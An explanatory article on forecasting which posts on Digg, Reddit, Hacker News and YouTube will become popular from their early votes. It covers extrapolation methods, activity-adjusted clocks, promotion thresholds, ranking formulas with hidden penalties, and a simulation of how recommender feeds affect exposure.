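# Predicting which new online posts will become popular from their first votes

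## How voting sites work and what a popularity forecast predicts

On the websites Digg, Reddit and Hacker News, users submit items, which can be links, posts, images or videos, and other users vote for the ones they like. The sites display items with many votes more prominently. All three sites receive far more items than any reader could look at, and a small share of the items gets most of the votes. The purpose of a popularity forecast is to identify those items early. The forecaster uses an item's early votes, meaning the votes it has at the time of the forecast, to estimate something about its final count. The final count is the number of votes the item has once new ones have nearly stopped coming, or on some fixed later date.

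The most detailed public evidence comes from Digg, a site for sharing news links, and dates from 2006 to 2010. In 2006, Digg's display rules were still simple enough that one can follow a single item from beginning to end.

### The life of an item on Digg

A user submitted a link to Digg with a title and a short description, and the submission counted as the first vote. The item then appeared at the top of Digg's "upcoming" list. This list ran from newest to oldest, 15 items to a page, so every later submission pushed the item down one place. *Using Stochastic Models to Describe and Predict Social Dynamics of Web Users* (Lerman and Hogg, 2010) reports 54 submissions an hour in May 2006, enough to push an item off the first page in about 17 minutes. If nothing more happened within 24 hours, Digg usually removed the item.

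Users could also find new items by marking other users as "friends". A separate friends page then showed them what those friends had submitted or voted for in the previous 48 hours. If Ann marked Ben as a friend, she saw his activity but he didn't see hers, and she became his follower, which Digg called a "fan". An item was therefore visible to the submitter's followers from the first minute, and each new vote made it visible to that voter's followers too. Lerman and Galstyan (2008), in *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg*, traced how this audience grew for about 200 items that reached the front page in June 2006. Slightly more than half came from submitters with fewer than ten followers. After ten new votes, almost half of the items were visible to at least 200 users through the friends page.

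On Digg, a user who liked an item "dugg" it, which added one vote. A user could also "bury" it as spam, a duplicate or inappropriate. Unlike a downvote on Reddit, a burial did not lower the item's count, but enough burials removed the item permanently.

Digg promoted an item by moving it from the new-items list to the front page. The company kept its promotion rule secret and changed it occasionally, but the number of votes and how fast they arrived both seemed to matter. In Lerman and Galstyan's data, every front-page item had at least 43 votes, and items still on the new-items list had at most 42.

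The front page had the same layout as the new-items list, with the latest promotion on top, but it changed slowly and had a much larger audience. *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation* (Lerman, 2008) reports that the vast majority of daily visitors read only the front page. Digg promoted 2.7 items an hour in the May 2006 data, so an item stayed on the first page for more than five hours. Votes came in much faster there than before promotion, then slowed as the item aged and newer ones pushed it down. After a few days the count hardly changed.

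### A few items take most of the votes

Digg promoted few of the items users submitted. Lerman followed 2,858 items submitted over roughly one day in May 2006, and Digg promoted 98 of them, or one in 29. *Predicting the popularity of online content* (Szabo and Huberman, 2008) counted 1,321,903 submissions between July 1 and December 18, 2007, or about 7,700 a day. *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (Lerman and Hogg, 2010) reported over 16,000 a day by 2010, when Digg was still promoting only about a hundred, or one in 160. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because Lerman tracked only Digg's technology section, but new items clearly became less likely to be promoted as the site grew. Most items that were not promoted finished with only the submitter's own vote.

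Promoted items also varied widely in their final vote counts. In the June 2006 sample, a fifth of them ended with fewer than about 500 votes, another fifth with more than 1,500, and a handful with several thousand. This distribution is long-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than they would be if vote counts clustered around an average, as people's heights do.

Newer data from other sites are skewed in the same way. On Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, people present their own projects in posts labelled "Show HN". *Show HN by the Numbers* (2026) covers 188,085 of these posts over 14 years and reports a median score of 2; a post with 50 points is in the top 6%. In January 2026, when Hacker News was receiving about 1,000 posts a day, 37.2% of Show HN posts and 26.2% of all others stayed at one point (Cnops, 2026, *Is Show HN Dead?*). Reddit discussions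 are just as skewed in size. In r/Gaming, a Reddit forum about video games, the average discussion contained 130 posts and comments, and the median one contained 22 (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*).

This inequality makes a forecast useful. In 2007, 72% of the votes on Digg went to promoted items, so someone who could identify those items while they were still on the new-items list would have found the ones that were going to get most of the community's votes.

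This skew also makes popularity hard to forecast. When a few very popular items raise the average to six times the median, the average is a poor guess for almost any single item. Early counts are also much closer together than final ones. Twenty minutes after the opening post, the r/Gaming discussions had about 4% of their eventual posts and comments, and the median discussion had four. At that point, a discussion that will end with 22 can look much the same as one that will end with several hundred. Sahu and colleagues also excluded every discussion that had already ended by then, so the typical submission did worse than these figures suggest.

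### Votes, views and interest

A post may have a low vote count because few people saw it or because those who saw it didn't like it, and the count alone doesn't show which. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (2015) reports researcher Eric Gilbert's finding that about 52% of the links that became popular on r/pics, Reddit's forum for pictures, were ignored the first time someone posted them. Users liked those links on the second or third posting, so it seems that too few people saw them the first time.

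The relation behind this is a multiplication:

**votes = views × interest**

An item's views are the number of users who have seen it, whether or not they voted. Interest, which the Digg researchers write as *r*, is the probability that a user who sees the item votes for it. Suppose 1,000 people see one item and 5% of them vote for it, while 100 people see another and half of them vote for it. Both items have 50 votes. If 10,000 new people with the same tastes then see each item, the first gains about 500 votes and the second about 5,000. Votes equal views times interest only on average, and chance has a large effect when the numbers are small. An item with an interest of 5% and 100 views would have five votes on average, but two or nine would not be surprising.

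Users' interest in an item depends on the item and its audience, while the number of views it gets depends largely on the site. Lerman and Hogg break an item's visibility, the rate at which users come across it, into the rates for the front page, the new-items list and the followers' page. Digg's layout and promotion rule governed all three rates, so an early vote count reflects the site's choices as well as its users' tastes.

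Outsiders can usually "observe votes, not visits", as Lerman and Hogg wrote of Digg. The same votes could come from frequent visitors who seldom voted or from infrequent visitors who voted for much of what they saw.

Reddit shows submitters how many views their posts get. *On reddit, roughly 500 views = 1 click* reports that an essay posted to the forum r/technology drew 175,000 views and over 1,100 upvotes, or about six upvotes per thousand views. The same essay had received over 600 upvotes on Hacker News, but without a view count from that site, we can't tell which audience liked it better. Only 310 visits to the essay came from Reddit, so if both counts are right, most of the people who upvoted it there had not opened it. Interest here means readiness to vote, which doesn't require reading the post.

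View counts are usually private, but on the social network X anyone can see them for most posts, according to X's *About view counts*. Site operators are best placed to measure users' interest in a post, which everyone else has to infer. Hogg and Lerman (2012) point out in *Social Dynamics of Digg* that Digg could have measured interest directly by recording what fraction of the users who saw an item voted for it.

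### Why so much of the evidence comes from Digg

Digg kept its view counts private but was unusually open about votes. Each item's page listed its voters in order, and researchers could also collect the names of a user's friends and followers. With both lists, they could label each vote as a follower vote, cast by someone who followed the submitter or an earlier voter, or as a stranger's vote. From this they could infer how the voter had probably found the item. Sahu and colleagues, who studied Reddit and the social network Bluesky, could track individual replies but used only the total votes for each post.

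In 2006 researchers used software to copy Digg's pages, which gave them the order of the votes but not the times. They added the times in October 2009 through Digg's API, which lets programs request data directly, and lost less than 8% of the data because some voters had deleted their accounts. Reconstructing the earlier follower links took more guesswork because researchers collected many of them only in February 2008. They discarded followers who had joined Digg after June 2006, but this method could wrongly keep a link from a user who was already a member then and began following someone a year later.

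Hogg and Lerman's data for June 2009 were much cleaner. They included over 3 million votes with their times, cast by 139,409 users on 3,553 items, and the network of who followed whom. But Digg had promoted every one of those items. It was receiving about 20,000 submissions a day by then, and the data omit the roughly 19,900 a day that it didn't promote. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the 2009 data about how popular a promoted item becomes, but very little about what distinguishes it from the items Digg didn't promote. All of this predates Digg's closure and its return in 2026.

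### What a forecast can predict, and for whom

The most ambitious forecast predicts an item's final vote count, such as 1,200 votes. Szabo and Huberman, for example, estimated an item's count after 30 days. Advertisers and the sites that sell them space can use the number itself, because the revenue from an advertisement beside a video or link rises with the audience. Lerman and Hogg suggest that a site could also charge different prices depending on how popular it expects an item to be.

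Often it is enough to predict whether the count will pass some threshold. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, consider this generally easier than predicting the exact count. Hogg and Lerman consider it the key task for a site like Digg, which has to choose a few submissions to highlight and doesn't need exact totals. The same is true of a reader who wants a short list of good items and a platform deciding which fast-spreading posts its moderators should check first. Sahu and colleagues mention this moderation use, as well as planning by people who post for a living.

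The difficulty of the prediction then depends heavily on the threshold. Lerman and Galstyan set it at 520 votes, Lerman and Hogg at 505, and Hogg and Lerman at the median of their sample. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025), a study of humorous images and posts, classes 4.73% of its posts as viral. Only about a fifth of the front-page items of June 2006 finished below 500 votes, so among promoted items a threshold of 505 separates the weakest from the rest. Among all submissions, the same threshold selects a few per cent at most, because an item that never reached the front page had no realistic chance of getting 505 votes.

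A forecast can also predict promotion, which is a decision by the site. Lerman and Hogg describe Digg's promotion rule as itself a prediction of what the site's users will find interesting. Szabo and Huberman call promotion a considerable source of pride for submitters. Digg stopped publishing its ranking of the most successful submitters in February 2007, citing concerns that marketers were paying them to push products. But a correct forecast of promotion does not determine how many votes an item will finally get. Items promoted in June 2006 ended with anywhere from under 200 votes to several thousand.

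Whatever the target, the forecaster has to choose when to make the forecast. One way is to wait for a set time. In the meme study, the earliest forecasts are made 30 minutes after posting. Szabo and Huberman measured time from promotion, so their forecasts covered only items that Digg had already picked. With a set time, the vote count differs from item to item and is the main evidence, but items that gather votes slowly have few votes to forecast from.

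The alternative is to wait for a set number of votes. Lerman and Galstyan proposed forecasting after the first 6 to 10, and Lerman and Hogg used the first 10 or 20. Every item then has the same count, so the forecast has to rely on how quickly the votes came and who cast them. Items that never reach that number are excluded. For one test, Lerman and Hogg kept only new submissions with at least 10 votes, which left 159 items from a site that received more than 1,500 submissions a day.

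Lerman and Hogg based some of their other forecasts on the first four readings from software that checked each item's page at intervals, so these forecasts followed neither rule exactly. The fourth reading came about four hours after submission for over half of the items, but many hours later for many others. They give this as one reason why these forecasts were better than those made from an item's first 20 votes, which usually covered a shorter stretch of its life.

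## Projecting the final count from the early count

The simplest popularity forecast multiplies the early vote count by a fixed factor. If past items on a site had about a sixth of their final votes one hour after promotion, a new item with 100 votes at that age should finish with about 600. This method, called direct extrapolation, uses the early count alone and ignores who voted, what the item is about and where the site displayed it. Szabo and Huberman tested it on Digg and YouTube in 2008. *A survey on predicting the popularity of web content* (Tatar, Dias de Amorim and colleagues, 2014) lists several later methods whose designers used it as the baseline to improve on.

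The Digg data contained about 60 million votes from July to December 2007, and the analysis used 17,097 promoted items that were more than 30 days old. For YouTube, Szabo and Huberman took 7,146 videos from the site's list of recent additions on April 21, 2008, and recorded their views daily for 30 days. The YouTube forecasts are for views rather than votes, and they start at upload, whereas the Digg forecasts start at promotion.

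### Counts on a logarithmic scale

Items differ so much in popularity that the number of votes gained is a poor measure of growth. An item that goes from 50 votes to 300 has gained 250, and one that goes from 500 to 3,000 has gained 2,500, but both have grown sixfold. Logarithms turn equal multiples into equal distances, so the natural logarithm (ln) of the count rises by 1.79 in both cases. Szabo and Huberman found that on this scale the early and later counts lay around a straight line:

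**ln N(later) = ln N(early) + constant + noise**

N is the count. The constant depends on the site and on the two times being compared, but not on the item, and its exponential is the multiplier. The noise is whatever made a particular item grow faster or slower than usual, and it averages zero. Because the noise is added to the logarithm, it multiplies the count itself, so a noise of 0.4 means that the item finished with about 1.5 times the count expected without noise, and −0.4 means about two-thirds of it.

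The noise was about as large for items with low early counts as for those with high ones, so one equation works for all of them. An item with 50 early votes and one with 500 are equally likely to finish 50% above their forecasts, although that is ten times as many votes for the second item. The noise roughly followed a bell curve, but both sites had slightly more very popular items than the curve predicts. Szabo and Huberman attribute the excess to the "most popular" pages, which gave the leading items extra exposure.

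*Novelty and Collective Attention* (Wu and Huberman, 2007), an earlier study of Digg, offers a reason why counts grow by multiples. It assumes that an item's count grows by a random percentage each minute. Because percentages compound, the count is a product of many random factors, and its logarithm is a sum of many random amounts. Such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The logarithms of the final counts fitted a bell curve well for the nearly 30,000 items that Digg promoted in 2006. On the fitted curve, the median item finished with about 700 votes, and two-thirds of items finished with between 360 and 1,350.

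Percentage growth also slowed quickly as items aged. Wu and Huberman followed 1,110 items minute by minute, and after three hours on the front page the growth rate was less than 3% of its starting level. They calculated a half-life of 69 minutes, the time it takes for half of the growth in the logarithm of the vote count to happen. An item that goes from 50 votes at promotion to 800 at the end (16-fold growth) would typically have reached 200 votes (fourfold growth) after 69 minutes.

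### A clock that runs on votes

The final count to expect from an item's first two hours of votes depends on when those hours fall. In 2007, Digg's users voted up to three times as fast at busy times of day as at quiet ones, and about 50% faster on weekdays than at weekends. Items promoted at noon Pacific time got about 400 votes in their first two hours on average, compared with about 200 for items promoted at midnight. A forecaster who applied the same multiplier to both counts would expect the noon item to end up twice as popular, but it may have led early only because more users were awake to vote.

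Szabo and Huberman adjusted for changes in site activity by measuring an item's age in votes cast across all promoted items. They defined a "digg hour" as the time users took to cast 5,478 of these votes, the average number per hour. Suppose one item is promoted at noon and another at midnight, and users cast 14,000 votes in the two hours after noon and 7,000 in the two hours after midnight. After two hours, the noon item is 2.6 digg hours old and the midnight item is 1.3. If the noon item has 400 votes and the midnight item has 200, each has received one in 35 of the votes cast since its promotion, so neither is really ahead. To compare them fairly, the forecaster waits until each has reached the same age in digg hours.

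Up to about the twelfth hour, early counts correlated more strongly with 30-day counts when measured by the activity clock than by ordinary time. Hogg and Lerman also found that this clock improved predictions for June 2009, when front-page items received about 4,000 votes an hour and the rate still varied threefold over a day.

A single clock suited Digg because most of its users were in North America. It would suit Reddit less well because each community's daily rhythm depends on where its members live. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) uses activity times to infer each community's time zone. A forecaster would probably need a separate clock for each large community. One clock might be enough for the Chinese social network Weibo, where most activity falls between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. Beijing time, according to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but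 Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025).

The clock also requires a running count of votes across the site. Digg provided one through its API, but YouTube updated its view counts no more than about once a day, so Szabo and Huberman had to measure time on YouTube in ordinary days.

### How well the early count predicted the final one

Szabo and Huberman set aside the 11% of Digg items that stalled soonest. For the rest, the correlation between the logarithms of the counts at one clock hour and at 30 days was 0.90, with a multiplier of 5.92. On YouTube, the correlation between the logarithms of the counts at day 7 and day 30 was 0.77, with a multiplier of 2.13. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line fitted to the logarithms accounts for, which is 81% for Digg and 59% for YouTube.

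A multiplier of 5.92 means that a typical Digg item had only about 17% of its eventual votes at the time of the forecast. A typical YouTube video already had 47% of its 30-day views, yet the YouTube forecasts were worse.

The Digg correlation rose to 0.98 after five clock hours and 0.993 after twelve. Szabo and Huberman also give a YouTube correlation of 0.92 after about five days. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.77 at day 7, because the correlation should rise as day 30 gets closer. On either figure, YouTube took days to reach a correlation that Digg reached in hours.

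Szabo and Huberman's best-known result is that their forecasts reached 10% accuracy after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. But their error measure squares the relative error. If the 10% is a squared error, the forecasts were typically off by about 32%, because 0.32 squared is about 0.10.

A retest on YouTube supports this reading. In *Previsão de Popularidade de Vídeos no YouTube Utilizando Padrões de Acesso Iniciais*, Pinto, Almeida and Gonçalves applied the method to 16,123 videos they found by searching for random keywords. The squared relative error was 0.238 at day 7 and 0.104 at day 12, which means the predictions were typically off by about 49% and 32%.

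### Short-lived and long-lived items

Digg's forecasts settled sooner because its items stopped collecting votes sooner. Most were links to breaking news, internet fads or technology stories, which soon went out of date, and their vote counts levelled off in about a day. YouTube received too many videos to feature each one on a front page. A new video got some early views from the list of recent additions, and after that people found it mainly through searches or suggestions beside other videos, which could continue for months. The average video was still gaining views steadily at day 30, so its "final" count depended on the date chosen to measure it.

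Lifespan depends on the content as well as the site. For *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025) collected hourly views for about 48,000 news videos from 75 countries. On average, a video reached half of its first-day views in about seven hours, but national averages ranged from four hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia. These half-lives exclude views after the first 24 hours, but Sargsyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 60% of news videos peaked early and then faded over a few days, much as Digg's items did.

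Some newer material stops attracting views even sooner. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) covers 7,532 hashtags that trended on Weibo in late 2024. They had 99.5% of their final views within 23.2 hours of posting, so waiting ten days to project the final count would be useless.

On Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which AI agents write the posts and comments, most posts are active for only hours, but a few stay active for days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. If that rule held indefinitely, the comment count would keep rising. A post would gain as many comments between its tenth and hundredth hours as between its first and tenth, so a forecast of its final count would mean little without a cutoff date.

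### Three ways to calculate the multiplier

To calculate a multiplier, the forecaster needs past items with known final counts. For example, three past items might have had 10%, 20% and 25% of their final votes at the age when the forecast is made. If a new item has 100 votes at that age, it will finish with 1,000 votes if it grows like the first item, 500 if it grows like the second, and 400 if it grows like the third. Szabo and Huberman compared three ways of calculating the multiplier from past items.

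The *log-linear* method uses the equation given earlier. The past items grew 10-fold, 5-fold and 4-fold from their early counts. The natural logarithms of these multiples are 2.30, 1.61 and 1.39, and their average, 1.77, is the constant in that equation. Exponentiating the constant gives a multiplier of 5.85 and a forecast of 585 votes.

That forecast is too low if the aim is to predict the average outcome. An item that finishes at double its forecast gains more votes than an item that finishes at half its forecast loses, so the noise no longer averages out once the forecaster converts logarithms back into votes. When the noise follows a bell curve, the following formula corrects for this:

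**forecast = early count × e^(constant + σ²/2)**

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, the average squared distance of the three logarithms from their mean. It is 0.152, which raises the forecast by about 8%, to 631. Many statisticians would divide by two instead of three when estimating a variance from three items, which would raise the forecast to 656. The choice made practically no difference for Szabo and Huberman because they had 10,825 past items from Digg.

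*Constant scaling* minimises the squared relative error. Let *s* be the share of its final votes that a past item had at the moment of the forecast, and *a* the multiplier. The forecast for that item would have been *a* × *s* times its true final count, so the relative error is *a* × *s* − 1. Squaring these errors, adding them up and setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives

**a = (sum of the shares) ÷ (sum of the squared shares)**

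In the example, the shares add up to 0.55 and their squares to 0.1125. The multiplier is therefore 4.89 and the forecast is 489 votes.

The *growth profile* method divides the early count by the average share. Tatar and colleagues trace it to a study of comments on Slashdot, a technology news site. The average share in this example is 18.3%, so the forecast is 545 votes. The percentage errors cancel out. The forecast is 45% too low for an item that finishes with 1,000 votes, 9% too high for one that finishes with 500, and 36% too high for one that finishes with 400.

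The table compares the three forecasts, assuming the new item is equally likely to finish with 1,000, 500 or 400 votes. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Method | Forecast | Typical miss in votes | Typical miss as a share of the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 631 | 262 | 42% |
| Growth profile | 545 | 277 | 34% |
| Constant scaling | 489 | 300 | 32% |

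Constant scaling gives the lowest forecast because percentage error weighs overestimates more heavily. A forecast of 1,000 for an item that gets 400 votes is 150% too high, while a forecast of 400 for an item that gets 1,000 is 60% too low. Measured in votes, both forecasts are off by 600, so the log-linear method can forecast higher to allow for the chance that the item does very well.

Szabo and Huberman's results largely agreed with the theory. They calculated the Digg multipliers from the first half of the data and tested them on the second. Constant scaling had the smallest relative error on both sites. The log-linear method had the smallest squared error in votes for early forecasts on Digg, but the gap narrowed for later forecasts. On YouTube, the three methods had nearly the same squared error.

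They recommend judging forecasts by relative error, because squared errors in votes depend too heavily on a few very popular items. An advertiser who pays by the view might still care more about the error in views. The choice doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to rank items of the same age, because each method multiplies every count by the same number and so keeps the items in the order of their early votes.

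### Items with the same early count

Two items of the same age with equal counts get the same forecast, even if they reached those counts differently. Pinto and colleagues describe two YouTube videos that had 10,665 and 10,070 views after seven days. In their random sample the constant-scaling multiplier was 1.92, which would put both videos at roughly 20,000 views by day 30. The first finished with 12,060 and the second with 51,815. The first had been very popular on its first day and then faded, while the second kept attracting views with no clear trend.

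Pinto and colleagues therefore gave each day's views a separate multiplier, from 1.22 for the first day to 6.15 for the seventh. Views on the seventh day count for more because they show people are still finding the video. The change cut the squared relative error by 15%, and by 69% for videos whose views spiked and then collapsed. Fitting a separate model to each of YouTube's categories helped much less. In the random sample, the error fell by about 13% for news and politics, but it barely changed for most other categories.

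A multiplier also depends on the sample it comes from. For videos that had appeared on YouTube's lists of top videos, Pinto and colleagues' multiplier from day 7 to day 30 was 1.41 instead of 1.92. Applying the lower multiplier to ordinary videos would usually underestimate their views.

Recent work with far more data still relies heavily on the early count. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SMTPD*, followed 282,000 YouTube videos for 30 days and trained a neural network to predict their popularity. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings at day 30 was about 0.85 when the network had only information about the video and its uploader. Adding the first day's views raised it to 0.96. It also cut the average error on a base-2 logarithmic scale from 1.56 to 0.73, or from a factor of about three to a factor of about 1.7.

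Even with a correlation of 0.96, a video with a forecast of 10,000 views could easily get 6,000 or 17,000. The ranking can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts because the view counts of the most and least popular videos differ by much larger factors than these errors.

### Why the Digg forecasts start at promotion

Szabo and Huberman's multiplier of 5.92 relates two counts taken after the jump in voting at promotion. No single multiplier would work for counts taken before promotion, because an item with 40 votes at that stage might finish with little more than 40 if Digg left it on the new-items list, or with over 1,000 if Digg promoted it.

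On Digg, only 7.1% of submissions in the second half of 2007 reached the front page, and Szabo and Huberman's method could not predict which ones would. YouTube had no such promotion step, so forecasts there could start at upload.

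## How display and promotion rules distort early counts

A site can raise or lower an item's vote count without changing anyone's opinion of it, because the site controls how many users see it. On Digg, an item's visibility depended on its position in a list and whether it had been promoted. Hacker News and Reddit re-sort items by votes and age, and many feeds now choose posts separately for each user.

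### Position in the list

Most Digg users looked only at the first page of a list. In May 2006, new items left the first page of their list after about 17 minutes, and promoted items left the first page of theirs after about 5.6 hours. Hogg and Lerman (2009), in *Stochastic Models of User-Contributory Web Sites*, had no records of page views, so they used a standard curve for how many pages people click through and chose values that roughly reproduced the vote counts. They estimated that 600 users visited Digg each hour, that 30% of them looked at the new-items list, and that only about one user in six went beyond the first page of either list.

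With these estimates, 180 users an hour would see an item at the top of the new-items list. The rate would fall to about 29 an hour after 17 minutes, when the item reached the top of the second page, and to about six an hour after 33 minutes, when it reached the top of the third. A promoted item would start at 600 users an hour and still get about 95 an hour when it reached the second page, more than five hours later.

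The exact figures are uncertain. Lerman and Hogg fitted a later model to strangers' votes from June 2006 and estimated that only 6.5% of visitors looked at the new-items list, but that those who did went much deeper into it. They also thought strangers might have found older items in other ways.

An item moved down the list faster when other users submitted more. By 2010, Digg was receiving 16,000 submissions a day, enough to fill a 15-item page in 81 seconds. Five votes from strangers in an item's first half hour would therefore have meant something different in 2010 than in 2006, even if users liked the item just as much.

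Newer evidence about position comes from Reddit's r/popular feed, which ranks posts from most of Reddit's communities in the same order for everyone. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. A high rank is partly a result of popularity, so they compared posts that had just moved up with posts that had not, matching them on age, rank, title words and comments. Moving up at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8% over the next two minutes, and moving up at least five places by about 10%.

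Comments also affected rank. Posts that had received more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up. A small early lead in comments can therefore improve a post's position, which brings in more comments and helps it move up again. Matching can't rule out every other cause, such as breaking news that lifts both rank and comments. The study also measured the effect of rank on comments, not votes.

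### Promotion to the front page

When Digg promoted an item, its audience changed suddenly. Suppose two items would each get votes from 19% of the users who see them, about the median interest that Hogg and Lerman estimated for promoted items. After five hours, both are on about page 19 of the new-items list, where hardly anyone except followers will find them. One has 39 votes, while the other gets its 40th and Digg promotes it, so the two now have different audiences even though users are equally interested in both.

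Suppose 19% of the people who see either of two Digg items would vote for it, but only one item is promoted because it has one more vote than the other. With 600 visitors an hour, the promoted item gains about 114 votes an hour at first. The other gets a few more votes from followers until Digg removes it at the end of the day. One real item with an estimated interest of 0.19 (the same 19%) finished with 740 votes, so a single early vote could leave two equally liked items hundreds of votes apart.

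Hogg and Lerman approximated the promotion threshold as 40 votes. The lowest count they saw on the front page was 44, but they checked the page only once an hour, so an item could have gained votes after its promotion and before they first recorded its count. Their model's estimate of the promotion time was typically off by about four hours, which they attributed mainly to voters having different numbers of followers.

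Lerman and Hogg later replaced the fixed threshold with a probability. For each vote count, they measured how often Digg promoted an unpromoted item before its next vote. This probability rose with the number of votes, and they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to it. An item's overall chance of promotion accumulates over successive votes. If it had a 5% chance after each of ten votes, it would have a 40% chance of being promoted at some point, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40.

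If Digg promotes items at a fixed threshold, an item's vote count determines whether it has been promoted, but if promotion is probabilistic, only one of two items with the same count and the same interest can end up on the front page. Digg's choice between them may not have been random, because its secret rule may have considered some other difference, such as how fast their votes arrived.

For an item still on the new-items list, the chance of promotion and separate forecasts for if it is promoted and if it is not are more useful than a single average forecast. If an item is equally likely to finish with 700 votes or 45, the average is about 370, which is far from either.

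### Ranking by votes and age

Hacker News ranks items by a score that rises with votes and falls with age. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, followed the top 60 items for several days and found that the formula in the site's published code was mostly accurate:

**score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties**

The exponent of 0.8 makes each additional vote count for slightly less than the one before. The exponent on age is larger, so every item eventually falls in the ranking. The penalties multiply an item's score by a number below 1.

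An item with 11 votes after one hour scores 10^0.8 ÷ 3^1.8 = 6.31 ÷ 7.22 = 0.87. A six-hour-old item needs about 92 votes to get the same score, because its divisor is 8^1.8, or 42.2, so (votes − 1)^0.8 must equal 36.9.

Similar formulas produce very different results. Shirriff (2009), in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, compared two versions of the Hacker News code. The older one had an age exponent of 1.4 instead of 1.8 and no exponent on votes. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, which draws on Reddit's old open-source code, Reddit's "hot" order required ten times as many net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every 12.5 hours of age. The table shows roughly how many votes an older item would need under each rule to rank equally with a one-hour-old item that has 11 votes.

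| Age of the older item | Hacker News, 2013 | Hacker News, older code | Reddit's old "hot" order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 33 | 21 | 16 |
| 6 hours | 92 | 40 | 28 |
| 12 hours | 321 | 87 | 83 |
| 24 hours | 1,290 | 207 | 761 |

A six-hour-old item with 60 votes would rank above the new item under two of these rules and below it under the 2013 formula. Users would like the older item equally well under any of these rules, but it would probably get fewer votes in the next hour under the 2013 formula because fewer people would see it.

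The 2013 formula also pushes down items that are still gathering votes steadily. If votes arrive at a constant rate, the score is proportional to *t*^0.8 ÷ (*t* + 2)^1.8, where *t* is the age in hours. Whatever the rate, the score peaks 1.6 hours after submission, when 0.8 ÷ *t* equals 1.8 ÷ (*t* + 2). The score then falls, and as newer items overtake this one, its votes are likely to slow even if users' interest hasn't changed.

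Rank didn't always follow the formula closely. To save computing, Hacker News recalculated an item's score when someone voted for it. It also recalculated one of the top 50 items, chosen at random, every 30 seconds. An item that had stopped getting votes therefore waited 25 minutes on average for a recalculation and could stay ranked too high until then.

### Hidden penalties

In 2013, Shirriff found penalties on about 20% of front-page items. Any title containing "NSA" (the US National Security Agency) appeared to get a multiplier of 0.4. Links to many popular sites, including GitHub, YouTube and the Guardian, appeared to get multipliers between 0.25 and 0.8. Because of the exponent on votes, a multiplier of 0.4 is equivalent to counting each vote as about a third of one. An item with 101 votes would rank like an unpenalised item of the same age with 33.

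A separate penalty applied to items with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. The published code multiplied the score by (votes ÷ comments)², although Shirriff suspected that the live site cubed this ratio. Even with the square, an item with 30 votes would have no penalty at 39 comments, but at 40 its score would be multiplied by 0.56, which is equivalent to losing about half its votes. One article about Chromebooks fell from fifth place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments.

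These figures are old, and Shirriff later added a note that the NSA penalty had ended. The operators of Hacker News still say in their FAQ that the basic method is to divide points by a power of the time since submission. The other factors they list are user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes "overheated discussions", weighting by account or site, and moderator action. They don't give the power or the size of any penalty.

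A Hacker News moderator told DeVault (*Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, 2017) that moderators lower the rank of posts that are "unsubstantive, baity or sensational", but that these posts typically stay on the front page. The moderator dang has explained that users' flags also lower an item's rank, and that enough flags close it to new comments and hide it from most users.

Several of these measures can affect the same item. In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) describes an essay about having parents who believe the Earth is flat. It stayed at the top of Hacker News for about an hour and then suddenly dropped to 26th. The moderators told Fisher that one of them had penalised it, the software that handles overheated discussions had acted on it, and users had flagged it. Because of the flags, the drop partly reflected users' opinions, but the vote count would not have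 shown that.

Outsiders can't be sure which rule is in force at any moment. Shirriff pointed out in 2009 that the operators of Hacker News could change the constants, and even the algorithm, while the server was running, so the rule in use might never have existed in a source file.

### Feeds chosen for each user

How well an early count predicts popularity also depends on whether everyone sees the same ranking. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) compared six ranking rules in a simulation where no post was better than any other. The simulation had 1,000 users and ran for 30 days in hourly rounds. An active user had a 30% chance of publishing a post, a 50% chance of commenting and a 20% chance of reacting. To comment or react, the user picked a post at random from a feed of up to 12 posts from the previous 36 hours.

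Morini and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each rule. They measured a post's popularity by giving it two points per reaction and one per comment, then correlated its score at each age with the number of times it appeared in feeds afterwards. When everyone's feed showed the most popular posts on the whole site, the correlation reached 0.98 by the second hour.

Three of the rules either reserved up to 60% of the feed for posts from accounts the user followed or drew partly on a feed built that way. Collaborative filtering instead recommended posts liked by users with similar histories. The mixed score combined recency, followed accounts, past likes and other signals.

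| Ranking rule | Correlation of early popularity with later exposure | Posts shown at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular on the whole site | 0.98 by hour two | 1.8% |
| Most popular, with places for followed accounts | 0.77 at its peak | 74.3% |
| Mixed score | below 0.24 | 97.6% |
| Newest, with places for followed accounts | below 0.15 | 93.1% |
| Collaborative filtering | below 0.03 | 99.4% |

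The sixth rule showed the newest posts on the whole site. It reached 38.5% of posts, but they dropped out of feeds too quickly for a useful correlation.

The simulated users chose at random, so early popularity carried no information about quality. It still predicted later exposure almost perfectly under site-wide popularity ranking, because that ranking kept showing the posts that had become popular early by chance. A forecast on a site like this could be very accurate without identifying posts that people like.

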